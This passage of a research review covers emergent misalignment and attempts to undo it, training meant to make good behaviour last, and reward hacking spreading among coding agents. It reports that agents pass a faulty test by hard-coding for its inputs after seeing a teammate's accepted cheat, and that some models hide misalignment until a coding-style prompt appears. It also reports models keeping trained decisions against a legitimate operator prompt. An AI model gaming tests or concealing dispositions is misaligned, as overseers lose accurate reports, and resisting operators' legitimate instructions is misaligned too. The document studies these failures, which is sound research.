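|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: harmful answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: harmful stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Code: harmful answers | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: harmful stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The repair removed a little under half of the added harm in both cases. It worked much better on the full-size trivia model, whose score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, than on the two smaller ones. The smallest code model scored no better after the repair (0.23) than before it (0.21). These scores count only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt, so they reflect how harmful a model might be at its worst.

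After the trivia repair, the models' stated intentions were almost back to normal, but their answers were still far more harmful than the original models' answers. This is an exception to the pattern Vaugrante and colleagues emphasize, that the models' descriptions of themselves tracked their behavior. A developer who only asked such a model about its intentions would conclude that the repair had worked.

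Other attempts at repair have had mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that good examples from most tasks reduced misalignment to a low rate in three open models, whatever bad data had caused it. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that most methods had limited effect on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. One repair also cut Llama's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8.

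Superficial features of the data may explain some of this disagreement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why a handful of good examples seemed to realign models almost immediately. Once the researchers removed those differences, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when later training weakens a model's good behavior, the model relearns it faster than it first learned it. Part of the old disposition can evidently remain in the weights when it no longer shows in the model's behavior.

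The same can be true of a bad disposition. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. They were about ten times as common when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as in a coding task. Even then, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, so the second round of training mostly worked.

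Mixing good examples with bad ones hid the misalignment more than it reduced it. GPT-4.1 models trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time on the standard questions, but 31.2% of the time with the coding prompt. A developer who suspects that some training examples rewarded selfish bargaining should therefore test the model on prompts like those examples.

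### Training that resists later training

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make good behavior harder to remove. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution, then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice.

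| Evaluation | Fall in comparison model | Fall in model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad advice, but the damage spread much less in the one trained on good traits. But the comparison model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

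The test of hostile prompts used a better comparison, with equal amounts of reinforcement learning for both models, so retention can be calculated. Without a hostile prompt, the trained model scored 0.455 on health evaluations and the comparison model 0.395, an effect of 0.060. With a prompt describing a bad medical adviser, they scored 0.336 and 0.144, an effect of 0.192. Retention is therefore 320%, because the prompt lowered the comparison model's score far more. The percentage is so high partly because the original effect was small, but the effect clearly grew. A prompt describing a good adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore prompts.

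Some other trained behaviors resist changes that an operator is entitled to make. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because some trained decisions persisted despite a legitimate system prompt to the contrary, and fine-tuning sometimes made this worse. Such stability would be a problem for a business that wants its agent to stop cooperating with a fraudulent partner.

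Teaching a model good values earlier in training may not be enough to make them last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that later fine-tuning quickly erases behavior learned in fine-tuning but not behavior learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Yet in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad examples, including those that had been much better aligned beforehand.

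### Cheating that spreads between agents

A trained disposition can also fail while the weights stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. One test for each problem was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions told agents not to write code for specific test inputs, and to report any problem they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

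When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in that file, 94% cheated too.

The gap between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the teammate's example. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. A fairer comparison added one accepted cheat to the record and kept everything else the same. Cheating then rose from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The study covers six commercial models, but the first 14 experiments used only Luna, so most of the detailed findings are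 about that one model.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before any cheat was accepted. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

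The effect could outlast the problem that caused it. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference was much smaller when a new agent took over with only written notes (39% compared with 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

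This is a failure of the default disposition because most of these agents followed the rule when they worked alone under neutral conditions. Nobody retrained them, and their instructions still banned cheating. But their context now included a teammate's success, which can change a model's choices just as a user's argument can.

Cheating on a task breaks an explicit rule and misleads whoever relies on the test, but it doesn't harm teammates, whereas defecting in a social dilemma is allowed and leaves a partner worse off. Copying a defector can also be sound reciprocity that protects the agent, a reason that doesn't apply to copying a cheat. And a cheat supplies working code that another agent might not have thought of, while defecting takes no skill. To test whether selfishness spreads the way cheating does, an experimenter could show an agent that a teammate profited by exploiting someone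 else, then pair the agent with a new partner who has done nothing wrong.

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, studied a setting closer to a social dilemma. They asked models yes-or-no personality questions before and after five-round games with two other players. Llama-3.3-70B's agreeableness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 after games with neutral players and by 0.32 when one player had instructions to win by any means. GPT-OSS-120B's score didn't change in either case.

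Repeating the system prompt every turn made Llama's fall larger (0.46), which the prompt's opening words, "You are a competitive game player", may help explain. Adding statements that matched the model's original traits reduced the fall to 0.06. But those statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so the reminder came close to supplying the answers. The scores also measure only what the models agreed with after playing, not whether they defected more against the next partner.

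### Who can cause each failure?

| Failure | Who can cause it | What it takes | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy play | A developer, perhaps by accident | Control over training and rewards | Every copy of the trained model |
| Emergent misalignment | A developer, or a customer with fine-tuning access | Hundreds or thousands of bad examples | The fine-tuned version |
| Spread of cheating | Any agent whose work others can read | As little as one accepted cheat | Agents that see the record |

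A developer can do the most damage but also has the best chance of catching it, by testing saved versions of the model throughout training. A customer may have no such tests and may not know that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could change the model's other behavior. A malicious customer needs even less data. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 10 adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, so its developer can't rule this out.

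Another agent can influence a model through a shared conversation or shared files, without access to the model itself. This influence is also the easiest to remove, since an operator can delete the record or start a new conversation. That no longer works if a developer has trained a model on those records. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in training data would cause lasting misalignment, but the insecure-code experiments give some reason to expect that they would.
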